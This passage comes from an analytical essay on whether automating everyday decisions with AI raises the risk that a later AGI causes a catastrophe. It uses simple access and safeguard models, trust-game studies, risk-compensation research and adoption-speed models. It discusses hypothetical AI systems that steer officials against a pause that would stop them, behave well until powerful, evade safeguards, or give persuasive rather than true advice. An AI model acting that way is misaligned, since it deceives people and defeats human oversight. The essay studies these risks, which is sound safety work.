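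| How AGI arrives | More capable systems join tools already in use | Suddenly, after a breakthrough |
| What people have to help them | A clearer view of the situation, and perhaps coordination on a large scale | Today's institutions |
| What to prepare now | Trustworthy tools, and plans for ambitious cooperation | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |

Forethought considers the sudden path unusually dangerous and suggests making it less likely by speeding up other uses of AI. It also doubts that AI will stay unimportant until AGI arrives, because technology rarely advances in large jumps and current systems already seem nearly capable of changing society. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* adds that a tool can matter without having many direct users. For example, journalists could consult an AI forecaster for their articles, as weather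 forecasters use satellite data.

The comparison supports Gooen's view that what people do with AI before AGI could matter a great deal. It does not show that automating most everyday decisions would put society on the better path, because a society that widely uses AI agents for shopping might still have no reliable way to judge a proposed AI treaty.

The better path could also create the danger St. Jules described. Forethought expects more capable systems to fit smoothly into tools people already use, so a dangerous system could inherit those tools' permissions. But society can get much of the benefit without taking that risk. For example, a government can ask an AI to predict the effects of a treaty without letting it sign one. Most of the wisdom Gooen hoped for would come from advice, at levels 1 and 2 of his scale, rather than from the agents at level 3 and above that account for most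 of the added access.

### When the advice is wrong

Forethought's main concern about AI advice is that powerful tools could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers can score an AI's election forecasts and correct it, but they have no way to score its advice on how much risk to accept for the benefits of AGI. A system trained to give answers that people find helpful might then learn to be persuasive instead of right. Users may not notice either, since people are bad at judging an adviser when they never learn the correct answers.

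Forethought also worries about "trust lock-in", in which a tool becomes so widely trusted that better ones can't replace it. If ministers always asked the same assistant which sources to believe, it could steer them away from its critics. Even without access to anyone's accounts, a dangerous system in that position could advise ministers against the pause that would have stopped it. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can inspect, so that people can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust.

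People might also lose the judgment they need to use their spare time well. The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about judgment in general, but someone who has let software settle every contract, job offer and quarrel for ten years has had much less practice at weighing evidence. Losing practice would matter less for decisions that teach people little, such as what to order from a menu. Gooen's hope is therefore most plausible if people automate those decisions and keep making the harder ones themselves.

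### Would useful AI remove the wish for AGI?

Raveh suggested that "primitive" AI might be enough for people, which could be true even if no one became wiser. He called this an immediate reaction that he had not thought about in detail.

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should build "Tool AI" but not systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, is capable but narrow, and an auction bidding program is autonomous but can do little else. Aguirre thinks that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, although some cures for diseases would take longer, and that people can wait for any further benefits of AGI until they know how to build it safely.

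A simple calculation shows why good tools might change the decision. Let *B* be the total benefit of AGI, *T* the part of it that tools already provide, *p* the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. Building AGI is worth the risk only if

*B* − *T* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *L* is 10,000. Without tools, AGI would be worth building if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%. If tools already provided 80 of the 100, the probability would have to be below 0.2%.

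This might persuade a government, but a developer could keep much of the profit from AGI while other people bore most of the loss from a catastrophe. Customers satisfied with their present chatbot would keep paying for it, and the developer could spend that money on building AGI. Strong sales might also convince investors that a more capable system would earn even more. The effect of these sales on AGI research is uncertain, because investors might have funded it anyway.

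It would also take only one determined developer to build AGI. If ten companies could build it, and each independently had a 90% chance of deciding that weaker systems were enough, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten stopped (0.9^10).

Aguirre wants limits on computing power and other rules to prevent companies from building AGI, rather than relying on them to lose interest. He argues that Tool AI would still be an enormous industry, so companies could do well under such rules. Useful tools might also make the rules more popular, because voters would give up less by supporting them. But companies that profited from these tools would also have more money to lobby against the rules.

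His proposal would also limit how far people could automate their decisions. He wants people to stay closely involved in what AI does and to make the important decisions themselves. When a system acts on its own, he wants a guaranteed limit on what it can do, with a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe that figure. An agent that could only buy groceries within a budget might meet this standard, but a general agent with access to a household's email, bank account and car probably would not.

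## When does the added exposure outweigh the added caution?

Automating everyday decisions makes a catastrophe more likely if it gives a dangerous system a better chance of getting enough access to cause one, and better safeguards can't fully offset that increase. This is most likely when failures are rare or hard to notice, and when people would otherwise have been slow to connect AGI to their accounts. The added access matters least when the system could have broken into those accounts anyway.

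### A model with three terms

Let *h* be the chance that a later system would do severe harm if it could, *a* the chance that such a system gets enough access to do it, and *s* the chance that safeguards then stop it. The chance of catastrophe is

*h* × *a* × (1 − *s*).

The numbers here are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true values. If *h* is 0.1, *a* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If everyday automation raises *a* to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the chance rises to 3%. *s* would then have to rise to about 0.67 to bring it back to 2%.

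More generally, if access rises from *a*₀ to *a*₁ and safeguards start at *s*₀, the risk stays the same when they reach

*s*₁ = 1 − (*a*₀ / *a*₁) × (1 − *s*₀).

This formula does not contain *h*, so someone who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of being dangerous and someone who thinks it has a 50% chance could agree on whether automation raises the risk. They would disagree about how much. For the same rise in *a*, automation adds a tenth of a percentage point to the first person's estimate of the risk and five points to the second's.

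If automation raises *a* only from 0.95 to 1, because a system could probably break in anyway, then *s* only needs to rise from 0.5 to 0.525 to compensate. The overall risk is higher in this case, at about 5%, but little of it comes from everyday automation.

Caution can also lower *h*, if developers respond to early failures by slowing down or training their systems more carefully. If *h* fell from 0.1 to 0.08, *s* would need to reach only about 0.58 to cancel the rise in *a* from 0.4 to 0.6. But *h* could also rise, if profits from everyday agents funded the development of AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

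### How the model can mislead

Automation can change several terms at once, so changing one while holding the others fixed can misstate the risk. If people stop checking their agents as they connect more accounts, *s* might fall to 0.4 while *a* rises to 0.6. The risk would then be 3.6% rather than 3%.

The terms are not independent either, since a very capable system would be better both at getting access and at evading safeguards. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be weak or strong. A weak one has a 20% chance of getting access, and safeguards then fail 20% of the time. For a strong one, the figures are 60% and 80%. Using the averages, 40% and 50%, gives the original 2%, but working out the two cases separately and averaging the results gives 2.6%, because most of the systems that get access are strong ones.

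Adding up layers of protection can mislead in the same way. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who spots 80% of hazards and an AI that spots 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of hazards get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If the AI misses everything the person misses, 20% get past both, the same as with the person alone.

### A world that delegates later

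People who had not automated their decisions beforehand could still start as soon as AGI arrived. Suppose *a* is 0.6 from the first day in the world that automated early. In the other world it starts at 0.4 and climbs steadily to 0.6 as people connect their accounts. If *h* is 0.1, *s* is 0.5 and a dangerous system acts at a random moment in the first five years, the results depend on how fast the second world catches up:

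| How long the second world takes to catch up | Its average *a* | Its risk | *s* the early world needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.59 | 2.95% | 0.51 |
| Five years | 0.50 | 2.5% | 0.58 |
| It never does | 0.40 | 2% | 0.67 |

If people would hand everything over within months anyway, automating early adds very little access and might give them useful experience. A society that delegated in a rush, without having seen agents fail, might have an *s* of only 0.4. Its risk would be about 3.5%, higher than the early world's 3%.

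There is evidence for both fast and slow adoption. Gans (2024) notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, a record at the time. But those users were trying a chatbot without giving it their bank details. Four years later, agents still made well under 1% of purchases at the retailers Accertify studied. People might adopt a much better agent faster, particularly if their employers insisted on it. Hospitals and banks would probably take longer than households because they would have to change their systems and satisfy regulators.

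A dangerous system might also wait to cause harm until people had given it more access. If it could behave well for five years while people in the second world connected their accounts, their hesitation would only postpone the danger. The extra years would still be valuable if researchers used them to find out what the system was like.

### When people stop checking

So far *s* has been a single number, but people's checking changes as they gain experience. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this as a game that two players repeat about 50 times. In each round, each player cooperates or cheats. Both get one point if they both cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. A player loses a quarter of a point for checking what the other did.

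A trusting player checks every round until the partner's honest moves outnumber the dishonest ones by three, then checks one round in four at random. With an honest partner, this uses about 3.7 points over 50 rounds, compared with 12.5 for checking every round. In the simulations, players copied strategies that earned more, and this one became the most common when each check took a small or moderate number of points. Trusting players also generally increased cooperation. These results suggest that it is sensible to check less as a partner's good record grows.

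Han and colleagues then added a player who cooperates until trust is established and cheats in every round after that. A trusting player takes four rounds on average to catch the cheating. Because checking only reveals what the partner has already done, the first betrayal always succeeds. A shopper can tolerate losing a few points this way, but random checks don't help if one action is enough to cause a catastrophe. When Han and colleagues made the stakes 1,000 times higher and shortened the games to about 20 rounds, cheating after trust was established became by far the most common strategy.

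The model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands. Someone who checked one action in four, and caught 14% of the harmful ones they checked, would let through about 28 harmful actions, on average, before catching one.

Han and colleagues offered these results as hypotheses about people, not as observations. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions whether trust and checking are so closely linked in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that reliance may depend more on how vividly people remember recent errors. If so, frequent small errors could keep people alert even when they trust the system overall.

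People also influence how much others rely on AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They learned the truth about the AI only by checking, and unchecked use made it seem better than it was. The study measured overreliance from 0 to 1, based on how often users accepted bad answers unchecked. It was about 0.3 when users only learned from each other's experiences, but rose to about 0.51 when seeing others skip checks made skipping them more attractive. Letting users see when others checked reversed the rise. An office could try this cheaply, perhaps by showing which reports a colleague had verified.

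A person can benefit from checking less even if their decisions get worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients whose condition might be severe, mild or one that treatment makes worse. Without AI, she pays for tests, and her decisions are worth 0.36 on average, or 0.12 after the cost of testing. An AI then tells her exactly which patients have the severe condition. Testing the others is no longer worth the cost, so she treats none of them, including the mild cases who would have benefited. Her decisions are now worth only 0.30, but she comes out ahead because she pays for no tests, while her patients get worse decisions and don't share her savings.

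### Do safeguards encourage people to take risks?

Better safeguards might lead people to delegate more because of *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risk when something offers protection. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous by studying the car safety rules, including a seat belt requirement, that the United States introduced in 1966. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence that drivers took more risks after the rules were introduced. He explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that the rules caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before.

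Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no extra risk-taking. Peltzman now calls his study "primitive", though he says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

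The size of the offset matters just as much for AI. Suppose new safeguards raise *s* from 0.5 to 0.7 while *a* stays at 0.4. The risk falls from 2% to 1.2%. If people feel safer and connect more accounts, raising *a* to 0.5, the risk is 1.5%, which is still an improvement. They would have to raise *a* to about 0.67 to cancel the benefit entirely. The later road studies suggest that a complete offset is unlikely, but AI agents may differ from cars.

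According to a review by Hedlund, summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), whether people compensate for a safety measure by taking more risks depends on whether they can see it, how much they think it protects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and whether they control the situation. An automatic check in a coding agent could easily meet all four conditions, because the programmer knows about it, trusts it, wants to save time and can decide what the agent may do. A bank's hidden fraud check is less likely to encourage a customer to take risks, because she may not know it exists.

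### Learning by use or by waiting

Whether practice is worth the exposure depends partly on whether people can go back. Gans shows this with a model in which using AI is the only way to find out if it is harmful. As an illustration, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 each year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 5 each year. Its expected value in the first year is then −0.5. If society adopts it fully and can drop it after learning that it is harmful, the second year is worth 0.7 on average. The total is 0.2, so trying it is worthwhile. If society can't drop it, the second year's expected value is also −0.5, and the total is −1.

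Gans wrote about harms such as misinformation and job losses, not catastrophe, but his distinction also applies to everyday automation. A household can easily stop using a grocery agent, whereas a clinic that has dismissed its receptionists can't quickly go back to having people answer the phone.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that people learn about the danger as time passes, however much they use the technology. In their model, society should adopt it slowly at first and speed up only once a disaster seems very unlikely. Companies adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. The model treats each year without a disaster as evidence of safety, which is reasonable for ordinary faults but not for a system that would behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

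People probably learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where nobody can reverse the spread of a technology. In this model, regulators get the best guarantee against bad outcomes by limiting how fast the technology can spread and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. Slower spread also gives people time to develop protections. A government could apply this to agents by allowing them into a limited number of bank accounts each year and raising the number if audits went well.

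*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that regulators decide whether a new system needs a restricted trial, and use the results to release or withdraw it. As a way to make people more cautious, automating everyday decisions is worth the extra risk only to the extent that it reveals problems such trials would miss.

### Rare failures and frequent ones

The number of failures a person notices in a year is roughly

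*n* × *f* × *v*,

where *n* is the number of decisions, *f* the share that go wrong and *v* the chance of noticing. Suppose a grocery agent places one order a week, gets one in 50 wrong, and its owner notices 90% of the mistakes. She notices about one a year, which may be enough to keep her checking. Now suppose she asks an AI about her pension once a month, it makes a serious mistake one time in 1,000, and she would notice 5% of these. On average, she would notice one every 1,700 years or so.

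She has good reason to give the pension adviser more authority, although its mistakes could cost her far more than the grocery agent's. The grocery agent makes small mistakes often enough for her caution to keep up with the access she gives it. Society could judge the pension adviser better than she can, because 100 million people using it as she does would together notice about 60,000 serious mistakes a year, but somebody would have to collect their reports.

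Improving AI leaves individual users worse off in one respect, because it gives them fewer failures to learn from. When Biswas gave simulated users a good AI and hard tasks, they relied on themselves in only 4.5% of the cases where that would have been better. With a poor AI, they did so in 26% of such cases.

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that safety measures that prevent early failures could delay the first serious one until AI is more powerful and the damage is worse, just as a climber with chalk on her hands can get higher before she slips and then falls further. This argument assumes that a serious failure must come eventually and that safety measures do nothing to limit the damage when it does. If either assumption is wrong, improving safety measures is worthwhile. For example, a spending limit that still works against a stronger system would reduce the damage from a later failure.

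Rare failures also leave people with less practice at taking over. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", drawn from work by Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from an AI's failures but lose skill steadily as time passes. To keep their skill constant, they must handle at least this share of cases themselves:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × failure rate + forgetting rate).

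If the learning rate is 100 times the forgetting rate, people need to handle 9% of cases when the AI fails one time in ten. They need to handle 91% when it fails one time in 1,000, and no company would automate a job and still have its staff do that much of it by hand.

The formula is probably too pessimistic, since people can also learn from cases where nothing goes wrong. Park, Kim and Han (2026) use a different model in *The enrichment paradox* and estimate that making people do 20% of the work themselves would preserve 92% more of their ability than in the model's baseline. They tested the model on school results from 15 countries, which is weak support for a claim about AI.
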